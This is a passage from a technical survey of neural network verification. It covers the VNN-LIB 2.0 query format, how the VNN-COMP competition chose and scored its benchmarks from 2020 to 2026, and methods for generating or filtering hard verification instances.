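The limits on y depend on the input x, and the proposers could not express this in VNN-LIB. So they added a *skip connection*, which carries the inputs past the other layers and places them next to the output. One more linear layer then combines the two. If the formula were 2x and the margin 0.1, for instance, the layer could compute z = y − 2x, and the specification would only need to require −0.1 ≤ z ≤ 0.1. The verifiers handled the additions with little difficulty, and nine tools received full marks on the benchmark in 2026.

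In the ml4acopf benchmark, the part of the network that predicts power-grid settings uses only matrix multiplication and ReLUs. But VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions, so the proposers also had to put the constraint checks into the network, which added sines, cosines, squares and sigmoids.

This made the query expressible, but a verifier now had to handle those functions inside the network. For ml4acopf, the format was therefore an inconvenience, and the main limit was the verifiers. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 instances, and NNV settled 19. Bright, a verifier that supports only ReLU networks, did not enter the benchmark. A format with sines would not have helped Bright, since it would still have had to compute bounds for them.

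To verify properties that involve two runs of a network, researchers merged two copies of the network into one ONNX file, as in Boetius and Leue's construction. Roy and colleagues object that a solver then cannot share bounds between the copies. A solver could in principle detect that the two halves of the file are identical, but the query does not mark them as identical.

Their other objection to all these workarounds is that the verifier no longer checks the file that runs in the product. LinearizeNN keeps the original layers, so a proof applies to the controller provided that the extra layers are correct. If someone had typed a wrong coefficient into the last layer, the verifier could return a valid proof of the wrong property. A person reading the specification would not notice the error, because the specification contains only the limits on z. To trust the result, an engineer has to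 check the added layers and confirm that the rest of the file matches the deployed network.

Software can make such errors less likely. The CAISAR platform lets a user write a property in a richer language, finds the operations VNN-LIB does not support, and adds them to the network as ONNX operators. The user no longer builds the layers by hand, but the verified file still differs from the deployed one. Alberti and colleagues regard it as an open question how much of a specification should go into the network.

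### What version 2.0 adds

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version on 14 December 2025, and the paper by Roy and colleagues followed in May 2026. A query now begins with a version number and a declaration of each network, followed by the assertions. The declarations cover most of what was missing:

- A query can declare several networks. `equal-to` marks two of them as the same file, and `isomorphic-to` marks networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.
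- Each network can have several inputs and outputs, each with its own shape.
- `declare-hidden` gives a name to a value computed inside the network, so that an assertion can refer to it.
- Every variable has a number type. The type `real` permits the solver to treat the network as exact arithmetic, although the deployed network rounds.

The standard now formally defines both the grammar and the meaning of a query. Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in Agda, the proof system that Vehicle uses, to check that it is consistent. They acknowledge that its definition of a query's meaning depends on a definition of what the network file means, and ONNX still has no formal definition. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for a subset of ONNX, but it had announced no release date by 2026.

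Several of the complaints by Cordeiro and colleagues still apply. Users must negate a property by hand, because they can only query whether suitable inputs exist. They must write limits for each pixel separately, because an assertion compares single numbers, not whole arrays. They also cannot refer to a dataset in a query. Languages such as Vehicle and CAISAR's address these problems by generating the queries automatically.

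The grammar's only arithmetic operations are addition, subtraction and multiplication. These are enough to state LinearizeNN's property without a skip connection, since an assertion can combine inputs and outputs. The sines and cosines in ml4acopf would still have to be computed inside the network.

### A monotonicity query with two copies

The small network from the first section computes y = 1 − |x₁ − x₂|. Suppose we want to know whether y can fall when x₁ rises and x₂ stays the same, with both inputs between 0 and 1. In version 2.0 the query is:

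```
 1  (vnnlib-version 2.0)
 2  (declare-network f
 3    (declare-input X real [1,2])
 4    (declare-output Y real [1,1]))
 5  (declare-network f_copy
 6    (equal-to f)
 7    (declare-input U real [1,2])
 8    (declare-output V real [1,1]))
 9  (assert (and (>= X[0,0] 0.0) (<= X[0,0] 1.0)))
10  (assert (and (>= X[0,1] 0.0) (<= X[0,1] 1.0)))
11  (assert (and (>= U[0,0] X[0,0]) (<= U[0,0] 1.0)))
12  (assert (== U[0,1] X[0,1]))
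13  (assert (< V[0,0] Y[0,0]))
```

Lines 2 to 4 declare the network, with a 1×2 input array and a single output. Lines 5 to 8 declare a second run of the same file, with its own names for the input and output. Lines 9 and 10 keep the first run's inputs in the unit square. Line 11 makes x₁ at least as large in the second run, and line 12 keeps x₂ the same. Line 13 is the negated property, that the second output is lower.

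The answer is sat, because with X = (0.5, 0.5) and U = (1, 0.5), the output falls from 1 to 0.5. If we changed the limits so that x₁ stayed below 0.5 and x₂ stayed above 0.5 in both runs, the network would compute y = 1 + x₁ − x₂. This rises with x₁, so the answer would be unsat.

The query is easy to read but hard for a verifier to handle. Line 11 relates two inputs to each other, so the allowed inputs no longer form a box. A tool built for boxes has to rewrite the query, for example by describing U as X plus a shift. Even line 13 could cause trouble because it contains a strict inequality, which Agate, a new verifier in the 2026 competition, could not yet read.

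Roy and colleagues expect `equal-to` and `isomorphic-to` to make solvers drastically more efficient, because a solver can reuse results from one network when analyzing the other, but they report no measurements. The tools described earlier that track the difference between two copies support the idea, but a solver benefits only if its developers have implemented such a method.

### Uptake in the 2026 competition

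Daggitt and co-workers supplied ready-made programs for reading the new files to make the change easier. These were 2 to 1,000 times faster than those in some existing solvers. The standard also lets a tool report which features it supports, so developers can adopt the format before their tools can handle several networks.

Benchmark proposers quickly adopted version 2.0 of the format, and all 24 benchmarks in the competition's regular track had a specification written in it. But all 24 also had a version 1.0 specification, so none depended on the new features, and tools fell back on the old version when they could not read something in the new one. The organisers aim to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

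Four benchmarks existed only in version 2.0 of the file format. They are in the extended track, which contains benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted for. Ladner and colleagues do not yet have descriptions of these four, but the benchmark names suggest that two compare pairs of ACAS Xu networks, one uses nonlinear conditions on a car's cruise control, and one has several kinds of input. Each has 50 instances with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. The table shows how many instances each tool proved and refuted, with a dash where the tool has no result.

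| Tool | Adaptive cruise control | Isomorphic ACAS Xu | Monotonic ACAS Xu | Smart turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 34 + 16 | 46 + 4 | 0 + 50 | 0 + 50 |
| Vibecheck | 32 + 17 | 34 + 4 | 0 + 50 | 0 + 50 |
| PyRAT | 32 + 17 | 40 + 0 | 0 + 50 | – |
| NNV | 18 + 1 | – | 0 + 50 | – |
| n2v | 23 + 16 | – | – | – |
| CORA | – | 28 + 4 | 0 + 47 | – |
| Tools with results | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

(In the cruise-control column, α,β-CROWN proved 34 instances and two other tools refuted 17, which makes 51. At least one instance therefore received both answers, and the competition's rules on rounding let both score.)

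Seven of the 13 tools settled no instances in any of the four benchmarks, while all 13 settled at least some instances of the original ACAS Xu benchmark. The format may explain this, but the extended track attracted few tools anyway. Its other two benchmarks had version 1.0 specifications, and only four tools settled any instances of one and five of the other. A missing result is also ambiguous, because the competition report leaves out any tool that timed out on every instance. For example, PyRAT has no result on smart turn, although its developers had added support for several inputs and several networks and entered every benchmark.

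Tools that could work with these queries usually settled most of them, and α,β-CROWN settled all 200. For these instances, then, support for the new kinds of query was probably a tighter limit than solving power. The benchmarks were not very demanding, however. Every settled instance of monotonic ACAS Xu and smart turn was a refutation, and a tool can find a counterexample by running the network on many inputs, without computing any joint bounds for two copies. (The refutations do not show that the ACAS Xu networks are faulty, since none of the ten original properties requires monotonic scores.)

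Isomorphic ACAS Xu is a better test because it required proofs about pairs of networks, and the tools' results differed clearly, ranging from 28 proofs to 46. On larger networks, the solvers very likely limit researchers more than the file format does. Researchers could already ask many questions about two copies of a network by merging files or building special tools, and SABRE, designed for such questions, still left more than half of its problems unsolved.

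## How the competition chose its benchmarks, 2020 to 2026

The VNN-COMP benchmarks are the closest thing the field has to a shared test set. Developers configure their verifiers for these benchmarks, and other researchers reuse them in papers, so how the competition chooses them influences what verifiers become good at. Between 2020 and 2026, the number of scored benchmarks grew from 5 to 30, and the organisers changed the selection rules several times.

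### The rules, year by year

The five benchmarks of 2020 all came from ACAS Xu, MNIST and CIFAR-10. In 2021 each participating team could propose one benchmark, with time limits totaling at most six hours. This gave every team an equal say but excluded anyone without a tool in the contest. In 2022 a team could submit or endorse two benchmarks, so an outsider could enter a benchmark with a team's support.

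The 2022 rules also required proposers to supply a program that generates new instances from a random seed, which makes it harder for a team to tune its tool to the exact instances in advance. The VNN-COMP website still lists seed-based generation among the things a proposer should provide.

The 2023 competition report by Brix and colleagues lists ten scored benchmarks and four unscored ones, but its rules section does not explain how the organisers decided which to score. One of the unscored benchmarks was Carvana UNet, carried over from 2022. Only α,β-CROWN had a result on it, and it was no longer in the competition by 2024.

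The current system dates from 2024. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes a vote among the tool participants. A benchmark enters the *regular track* if at least half of them vote for it, and the *extended track* if at least one but fewer than half do. The organisers score both tracks but rank the tools separately in each.

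| Year | How benchmarks qualified | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | first competition | 5 benchmarks, from ACAS Xu, MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| 2021 | one proposal per team, at most six hours | learned database indexes (NN4Sys) join |
| 2022 | two submitted or endorsed per team, random instances compulsory | 12 scored |
| 2023 | no selection rule in the competition report | 10 scored, 4 unscored |
| 2024 | vote of the tool participants | 12 regular, 8 extended |
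| 2025 | same vote | 16 regular, 9 extended |
| 2026 | same vote | 24 regular, 6 extended |

(The winner's score in the 2024 extended track was 900. A benchmark is worth at most 100 points, so that score needs nine benchmarks, and either the count of eight or the score must be wrong.)

Every benchmark received at least one vote in 2024, 2025 and 2026, so the vote has never excluded a benchmark and has only decided its track. A tool team can secure a place in the extended track by voting for its own proposal, but a proposer without a tool has no vote and needs one from at least one team. The regular track matters more in practice, with 13 tools ranked in 2026 compared with six in the extended track.

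The 2026 report is inconsistent about which track some benchmarks belong to. Its overview still labels several of them "extended", apparently because Ladner and colleagues copied the labels from the year before. The counts below follow the report's statistics and results, which put 24 benchmarks in the regular track.

### The six-hour limit

The competition has limited each benchmark's total time since 2021. The limit is six hours, which a proposer can divide among a few long instances or many short ones. VGGNet16, which tests a large ImageNet classifier, reaches exactly six hours with 18 instances, and safeNLP does so with 1,080 instances of 20 seconds each.

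The limit is also why ACAS Xu instances now get only 116 seconds each, although some originally took days. It rules out a benchmark of problems that each need a day.

The organisers have not applied the six-hour limit to every benchmark. In 2026 the time limits in LinearizeNN added up to 15 hours and those in ml4acopf to 11.5 hours. Ladner and colleagues state the rule and list both totals but do not explain the exceptions.

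### What kinds of property the benchmarks contain

The table below sorts the scored benchmarks by type of property, using only the regular track from 2024 onwards. Each benchmark counts once, under these rules:

- *Image norm ball*: local robustness around a given image. This includes VGGNet16, where some instances change only a few pixels, and YOLO, where the network must still detect an object.
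- *Semantic*: the inputs represent a semantic perturbation.
- *Control*: the network steers something, or certifies that a controller is safe or stable.
- *Application*: the property comes from some other engineering task.
- *Synthetic*: someone constructed the problem to test verifiers.

| Type | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Instances in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image norm ball | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 1,125 |
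| Semantic | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1,273 |
| Control | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 338 |
| Application | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 325 |
| Synthetic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 312 |
| Total | 12 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 3,373 |

The 2020 benchmarks would fill only two of these rows, with ACAS Xu in the control row and the MNIST and CIFAR-10 benchmarks in the row for image norm balls.

Two of the assignments for 2026 are debatable. MalBeWare, which classifies malware, has no published description of its specifications. It counts as a norm-ball benchmark here because its networks classify inputs with about 4,000 values, roughly the size of a small image. ReluSplitter counts as synthetic because a program rewrites existing networks to make them harder to verify, but its properties come from older benchmarks, mostly for images. Depending on how these two are classified, there are between eight and ten norm-ball benchmarks;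 the count here is nine.

The competition's benchmarks are much more varied than those in the typical paper, which tests one classifier on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Norm-ball benchmarks are still the largest group, and their number more than doubled in 2026, to nine. The increase is weak evidence of new interest in them, because four of the nine had been in the extended track in 2025.

Semantic perturbations account for 38% of the 3,373 instances, mostly because one benchmark, safeNLP, supplies 1,080 of them. Without safeNLP, the semantic share drops to 8% and the norm-ball share rises from 33% to 49%. SafeNLP has so many instances only because its proposers set a short time limit, so the percentage of all instances that a tool solves depends heavily on how well it handles one small text classifier design.

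The official ranking avoids this problem by giving every benchmark the same weight. The best tool on a benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share. Cersyve has only 12 instances, so each one counts about 90 times as much as an instance of safeNLP.

Weighting benchmarks equally creates a different problem, because the ranking then depends on how the tests are divided into benchmarks. CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet formed a single benchmark in 2022. Since 2024 they have counted as two, so together they have twice the weight of ACAS Xu, although they come from the same team and test similar networks on the same kind of property.

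### Old benchmarks rarely leave

All ten benchmarks scored in 2023 were in the regular track in 2026. Four of them (ml4acopf, ViT, VGGNet16 and traffic sign recognition) had been in the extended track in 2024 and 2025.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 regular benchmarks. All 16 returned in 2026, joined by seven from the extended track and one entirely new benchmark, Challenging Certified Training, for a total of 24. The other new material in 2026 was in the extended track, in the four benchmarks that exist only in version 2.0 of VNN-LIB.

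At least 14 of the 24 benchmarks go back to 2023 or earlier. A stable set lets readers compare results across years, but it also favors teams that have spent several years adapting their tools to the same networks. A team with a new tool has to catch up on that work before it can show whether its method is better.

Benchmarks with the same name are less comparable across years than they appear, because the random seed changes the instances. The table shows the largest number of proofs and refutations by a single tool that settled the whole benchmark.

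| Benchmark | Instances | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 proved, 47 refuted | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
| Collins bearing life | 62 | 35 proved, 27 refuted | 45 proved, 17 refuted |
| TLL Verify Bench | 32 | 15 proved, 17 refuted | 20 proved, 12 refuted |

ACAS Xu has fixed properties, so the answers stay the same. The mix of answers changed in the other two benchmarks, so at least ten Collins instances and five TLL instances were different. A tool that solved more instances in these two benchmarks in 2026 may have improved or may have had easier instances.

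The organisers know that the current benchmarks do not track progress well. The reports for 2023, 2025 and 2026 all suggest scored benchmarks designed for comparing one year with the next, and the 2026 report still lists this as an idea for future competitions.

### Who proposes the benchmarks

Anyone can propose a benchmark, and the organisers hold the discussion in a public GitHub thread. In practice, most regular benchmarks come from groups that also enter a tool.

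| Proposer | Regular benchmarks in 2026 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN team | CIFAR100, LSNC-ReLU, NN4Sys, SoundnessBench, TinyImageNet, ViT, YOLO | 7 |
| Other groups with a tool in 2026 | cGAN, Challenging Certified Training, CORA, LinearizeNN, ReluSplitter, VGGNet16 | 6 |
| Developers of tools from earlier years | distribution shift, TLL Verify Bench | 2 |
| Others | cersyve, Collins bearing life, MetaRoom, ml4acopf, safeNLP, SAT ReLU, traffic sign recognition | 7 |
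| No proposer named | ACAS Xu, MalBeWare | 2 |

The winning team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, one of them (NN4Sys) jointly with researchers at Northeastern University. Its share has risen slowly, from two of 10 in 2023 to three of 12 in 2024, four of 16 in 2025 and seven of 24 in 2026. The boundary between the groups is also blurred, since one of MetaRoom's five proposers had co-led the α,β-CROWN team in 2023.

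Tool developers also run much of the competition. Of the 11 organisers the VNN-COMP website names for 2026, seven belonged to a team that entered a tool that year. None of the 11 belonged to the 2026 α,β-CROWN team. Neither of the two organisers responsible for benchmarks entered a tool, though one proposed the SAT ReLU benchmark.

This overlap has an innocent explanation. Whoever proposes a benchmark has to know which operations verifiers support, export the network correctly, negate the property and choose instances that are neither trivial nor impossibly hard. Few people outside the tool teams can do all this, and outsiders gain less from it. Barring tool developers from proposing benchmarks would have removed more than half of the regular benchmarks in 2026.

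### What a team can gain by proposing and voting

A team whose tool handles an unusual kind of network can gain an advantage by proposing a benchmark with such networks. If the benchmark enters the regular track, the tool can earn up to 100 points while most competitors earn none. On LSNC-ReLU in 2026, for instance, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each scored 100 and the next tool scored 11.

FastBATLLNN, which took part in 2023, is the extreme case. It works only on "two-level lattice" networks, a design that permits fast verification. The only benchmark it could enter was TLL Verify Bench, which its own developer had proposed. It got full marks there, but so did the general-purpose tools NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, and it finished last overall with 100 points. One favourable benchmark therefore helps a team only to a limited extent, and a team near the top would need several to change its rank.

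A tool gains more from supporting many kinds of network than from scoring highly on a few benchmarks. In 2026, Bright, which handles only ReLU networks of two common designs, scored on 11 of the 24 regular benchmarks and averaged 91 points, while NNV scored on 19 and averaged 61. Bright beat NNV by about 1,000 points to 811 on the 11 benchmarks it entered, and it also settled more instances overall. But NNV earned another 339 points on eight benchmarks that Bright did not enter, and finished two places higher.

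That ranking could easily mislead a reader who needs a verifier for an ordinary ReLU classifier. The total score combines the range of benchmarks a verifier can handle with how well it performs on them, and range counts for more each time the regular track grows.

This gives teams a reason to vote selfishly. A team with a narrow tool would likely want a small regular track made up of benchmarks it supports, while a team with a broad tool would likely want the track to include every benchmark. The reports list each benchmark's track but not the votes, so readers can only infer the teams' motives from the outcome.

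In 2026 the developers of seven of the 13 tools, including α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, said their tools took part in every regular benchmark. If each tool had one vote, these teams had just over half the votes and could have put any benchmark into the regular track without help from the others. This may be why so many benchmarks moved up that year, though the rule refers to "tool participants" and does not specify whether a group with two tools has two votes.

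Self-interest alone does not explain the outcome, however. Only three tools settled any instance of the traffic sign benchmark, and only four settled any of VGGNet16. Since each benchmark needed votes from at least half the participants, several teams must have voted for benchmarks on which they then scored nothing. They may have overestimated their tools or thought the competition should include harder networks.

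The α,β-CROWN team has also made at least one of its benchmarks more accessible to other tools. In 2025 it replaced its 2024 Lyapunov benchmark, which contained sines and cosines, with LSNC-ReLU. Few tools benefited, but the change suggests that the team was not merely seeking an advantage.

### Would the winner have won without its own benchmarks?

The table uses the published scores to split the 2026 totals of the four leading tools into points from the seven benchmarks proposed by the α,β-CROWN team and points from the remaining 17.

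| Tool | The team's seven | Other 17 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 643.9 | 1,700.1 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | 646.1 | 1,632.5 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 380.6 | 1,433.0 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 352.9 | 1,372.6 | 1,725.5 |

α,β-CROWN got full marks on every benchmark that its team had not proposed. (The extra 0.1 comes from rounding.) It lost points only on its own, and Vibecheck did slightly better than α,β-CROWN on those seven. Without them, the winner's lead would have grown from 65 points to almost 68.

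One of the seven benchmarks, ViT, uses small transformer networks for images. A third tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN had 123. ACT's result lowered every other tool's score on ViT. Without ACT, α,β-CROWN moves ahead of Vibecheck across the seven, but by less than two points.

The seven benchmarks therefore did not decide first place in 2026, but they did increase the top two's lead over the rest. α,β-CROWN's lead over PyRAT averaged 38 points per benchmark on the seven and 16 on the others. This is probably because the seven include large image classifiers, transformers and an object detector, which need the fast bound propagation on graphics processors that α,β-CROWN was built around. These networks are also sensible to test, so a large lead on them does not by itself indicate an unfair choice.

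Lower in the ranking, the choice of benchmarks does change the order. Without the seven benchmarks, CORA would overtake NNV for fifth place and n2v would overtake Bright for seventh. Differences this small between mid-table tools do not show that one verifier is better than another.

Teams also influence the benchmarks in a subtler way that the recount cannot measure. They tend to propose problems that their own methods can at least partly solve, because they need to check that a benchmark works. They have little reason to propose a property that no current tool can handle, and under the six-hour limit such a property would produce only timeouts. Outside submissions are the best remedy, and the seven in the 2026 regular track include some of the most distinctive properties in the competition, concerning the remaining life of a bearing, the limits of a power grid and the meaning of a sentence.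 Ladner and colleagues hope that the new version of VNN-LIB will encourage more difficult proposals.

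## Choosing instances that can tell verifiers apart

A benchmark can rank two verifiers only through instances that one settles and the other doesn't, and a random sample of test images contains few of these. The CORA benchmark in the 2026 competition has 180 local robustness instances for nine image classifiers, and its description mentions no filtering. According to Ladner and colleagues, SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that never splits a problem into cases, settled 147 of them. The best tools settled 152, so years of work on branch and bound added only five instances. At least some of the remaining 28 were too hard for every tool within the time limit.

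Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University measured the mix on a larger scale. Kaulen trained six image classifiers to be easy to certify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Only 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks (5%) timed out. The table shows what a typical sample of 100 CIFAR-10 images would contain for two of these networks at ε = 2/255.

| Outcome | Standard network | Wider network |
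|---|---|---|
| Wrong label before any change | 16 | 15 |
| Counterexample found | 11 | 11 |
| Proved robust | 66 | 60 |
| Timeout | 7 | 14 |

A misclassified image is its own counterexample, so those instances require only one run of the network.

The few hard instances can still affect which network ranks as more robust. The standard network has a certified accuracy of 66.0%, and the wider network has 60.3%. If all the timeouts were robust, the figures would be 72.6% and 74.6%, and the wider network would be ahead. Determining which network is more robust requires a stronger verifier.

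### Filtering out the easy instances

Many proposers discard easy images before they draw their sample. The α,β-CROWN team did this for ViT, a benchmark with ε = 1/255 and two small vision transformers that classify CIFAR-10 images. The team attacked each image with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which starts at a random point in the ball and repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most reduces the correct label's lead. If a step leaves the ball, PGD moves the image back inside. The team allowed 100 steps per attempt and 1,000 attempts per image, and dropped every image for which the attack found a counterexample.

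It also dropped the images that a method like CROWN could easily prove. CROWN is plain linear bound propagation without splitting, and α,β-CROWN builds on it. The team then drew 100 of the remaining images at random for each network.

No tool found a counterexample in the ViT benchmark in 2026. This makes a false proof hard to detect, because the competition penalises an "unsat" answer only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. The team acknowledges this weakness. For CIFAR100, it again removed the images that CROWN could verify, but kept some with known counterexamples, which make up about 18% of the benchmark. The best tools found counterexamples for 33 of the 200 instances in 2026, or 16.5%.

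Another option is to keep the easy instances and give them less weight. Brix and colleagues report that in the 2021 competition, a counterexample earned one point instead of ten if a simple attack could also find one. The organisers dropped this distinction the next year.

### How a filter can tilt a comparison

Suppose verifiers A and B each settle 80 of 100 instances, with 70 in common. If we drop the instances A settles, 20 remain. B settles ten of these and A settles none, although both settled the same number on the full set.

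Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a filter of this kind to evaluate their new verifier, VeriStable, in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*. They generated 608 problems on MNIST networks and ran two other verifiers, α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB, for 200 seconds on each. They discarded every problem that either one solved, which left 90, and then those that no verifier in the study could solve, which left 51. With a limit of 900 seconds, VeriStable solved 48 of these, α,β-CROWN 40 and MN-BaB 20.

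The first filter removed 518 problems on which at least one rival had been fast, and the paper does not report how VeriStable did on them. If α,β-CROWN solved nine more of those than VeriStable, it would be ahead on the full set. The paper also compares the tools on five competition benchmarks without this filter, where VeriStable led by only 528 to 525.

The second filter did not change the gap between the tools, but it made the percentages look better. VeriStable solved 94% of the 51 problems, which is 53% of the 90.

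Duong and colleagues had good reason to want hard problems, since VeriStable's improvements speed up a search that easy problems never require. The set is well suited to comparing versions of VeriStable. A fairer filter for comparing VeriStable with other tools would drop only the problems that every tool solves quickly, because removing those leaves the gaps between the tools unchanged.

The CROWN filter's effect is harder to predict. Tools get no credit for images that plain linear bounds can verify, and SuperSimple, which relies on such bounds, proved nothing on CIFAR100 or TinyImageNet. The remaining instances favour tools with strong branch and bound, such as α,β-CROWN. But they could also favour a tool with a different kind of bound, which might verify some images that CROWN cannot and fail on others that CROWN can. Measuring the effect would require running all the tools on the discarded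 images as well.

The percentage of instances proved in a filtered set is also not the network's certified accuracy. α,β-CROWN proved 127 of the 200 CIFAR100 instances (63.5%), but the benchmark excludes every image that CROWN could prove. Such a percentage can be misleading. In the invented example below, each network has 1,000 test images, and the filter keeps only those that neither the attack nor simple bounds can settle.

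| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified or broken by the attack | 450 | 450 |
| Proved by simple bounds | 450 | 530 |
| Left after filtering | 100 | 20 |
| Of these, proved by the full verifier | 60 | 5 |
| Score on the filtered set | 60% | 25% |
| Certified accuracy | 51% | 53.5% |

Network B is slightly better by certified accuracy, yet its score on the filtered set is less than half of A's.

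### Varying the network by design

Researchers can also generate instances according to a plan instead of filtering a sample. *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification* (Xu, Shriver and colleagues, 2020) raises the concern of *selection bias*, because test problems that developers choose themselves may not represent any broad or important group. The paper's program, GDVB, takes one network and one property and systematically varies the features that affect verifiers.

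To find these features, they changed one thing at a time in trials on MNIST networks. They identified nine: the number of neurons, the number and type of layers, the activation function, the number of inputs and their range, the ball's radius and centre, and the learned weights. These features affected verifiers differently. A larger radius slowed Reluplex but not Neurify, so a test set that varied only the radius would give a one-sided comparison.

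GDVB varies seven features, each with five or six levels, which gives 112,500 combinations. To keep the number manageable, it uses a *covering array*, a list in which every pair of levels of any two features occurs at least once. With three features at two levels each, four problems are enough instead of eight:

| Neurons | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
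| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |

Xu and colleagues used GDVB to generate 30 problems from an MNIST classifier with about 48,000 neurons and 44 from DAVE-2, a network with about 83,000 neurons that steers a car from camera images. GDVB trained a new network for each problem to imitate the original and repeated the training five times to average out the effect of random starting weights.

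Nine verifiers then had up to four hours per problem. Neurify did best, solving an average of 22.0 of the 30 MNIST problems and 19.2 of the 44 steering problems. Among the lower-ranked verifiers, the order depended on the starting network. Planet solved more problems than Reluplex on MNIST, averaging 7.0 to Reluplex's 3.2, but fewer on steering, averaging 3.4 to 4.4.

Spreading features evenly does not guarantee a useful range of difficulty. Duong and colleagues generated 608 problems with GDVB, and the two competing verifiers solved 85% of them within 200 seconds. GDVB also gives unusual combinations of features as much weight as common ones. Its networks are imitations of an original network, and a proof about an imitation does not apply to the original.

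### Rewriting a network to make it harder

Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, object that retraining takes a lot of computation and often produces problems with unknown answers. Their program, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify. It does this by turning stable ReLUs, which a verifier can treat as linear, into unstable ones. A simple identity shows how this is possible:

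> relu(z) = relu(2 + relu(z − 2) − relu(2 − z)).

The expression inside the outer ReLU always equals z, so the two sides agree for every z. If z ranges from 1 to 3, the ReLU on the left is stable and outputs exactly z. On the right, the inputs of the two inner ReLUs range from −1 to 1, so both are unstable. A verifier might bound the first inner ReLU from above by (z − 1)/2 and the second from below by 0. The upper bound on the whole expression is then 2 + (z − 1)/2. At z = 1 this gives 2, although the true value is 1. The verifier has to use tighter bounds or split a ReLU to recover the lost precision.

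The correct answer stays the same because the function does not change. This is valuable because nobody knows the correct answer to a hard instance that no tool has settled. *SoundnessBench* and *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* also try to provide hard instances with known answers.

Kaulen and colleagues report that ReluSplitter was already a competition benchmark in 2025. In 2026 it had 120 instances, made up of problems from four older benchmarks and harder versions of those problems. The harder versions had three times the time limit. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 instances, so the benchmark separated only the tools below the top two, from NeuralSAT and ACT with 108 each to n2v with 33.

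SuperSimple's attack found all 24 counterexamples, as one would expect, because an attack depends on the network's outputs, which the rewriting does not change. The added difficulty is also artificial. A developer could write a step that recognises the rewritten neurons and merges them again, which would raise the tool's score without improving its performance on ordinary trained networks.

### Sampling by running time

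For the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, Kaulen sorted the 60,000 tasks into four groups by how long α,β-CROWN had taken. The benchmark contains ten instances for each of the six networks:

- two that took up to 10 seconds
- two that took 10 to 100 seconds
- three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds
- three that timed out

Timeouts therefore make up 30% of the benchmark, compared with 5% of the original tasks. The method requires a lot of computation, since the 2,994 timeouts alone took about 35 days of running time.

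The 2026 results varied widely. With an average limit of six minutes per instance, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 instances, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20, PyRAT 16, SuperSimple 11, n2v 4 and NNV 3. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and SuperSimple each found 11 counterexamples, so they differed only in how many instances they proved. α,β-CROWN proved 27, Vibecheck 22 and SuperSimple none.

This sample is also based on one tool, but it keeps instances of every difficulty for that tool. It includes more of α,β-CROWN's failures than a random sample would, which probably puts α,β-CROWN at a slight disadvantage and makes its first place more convincing. A researcher could estimate performance on the full test sets by weighting each group by its original size, but the competition report gives that size only for the timeouts.

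### What a minimal verifier can settle

Kaulen entered the verifier SuperSimple in the 2026 competition partly to identify benchmarks that had become too easy. SuperSimple first runs a PGD attack. If the attack finds no counterexample, it tries to prove the property with CROWN, and then with α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds to tighten them. If neither proves the property, it returns "unknown". It ran on a machine without a graphics processor.

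SuperSimple settled 1,551 of the 3,373 regular instances (46%), while α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 (94%). Much of SuperSimple's total came from safeNLP. Without that benchmark, the shares fall to 32% and 91%. The table gives the number of settled instances for each benchmark, with a dash where SuperSimple has no result.

| Benchmark | Instances | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN | Tools that settled all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
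| MalBeWare | 150 | 149 | 150 | 1 |
| Distribution shift | 72 | 61 | 72 | 6 |
| CORA | 180 | 147 | 152 | 0 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 823 | 1,080 | 2 |
| SAT ReLU | 100 | 65 | 100 | 4 |
| cersyve | 12 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 92 | 186 | 3 |
| ReluSplitter | 120 | 52 | 120 | 2 |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 15 | 60 | 9 |
| ml4acopf | 69 | 17 | 68 | 0 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 11 | 38 | 0 |
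| SoundnessBench | 60 | 11 | 59 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 35 | 177 | 0 |
| CIFAR100 | 200 | 33 | 160 | 0 |
| NN4Sys | 194 | 26 | 194 | 1 |
| YOLO | 72 | 8 | 66 | 0 |
| ViT | 200 | – | 123 | 1 |
| Collins bearing life | 62 | – | 62 | 7 |
| MetaRoom | 100 | – | 99 | 0 |
| LSNC-ReLU | 80 | – | 80 | 2 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 32 | – | 32 | 5 |
| cGAN | 21 | – | 20 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 | 18 | – | 18 | 1 |
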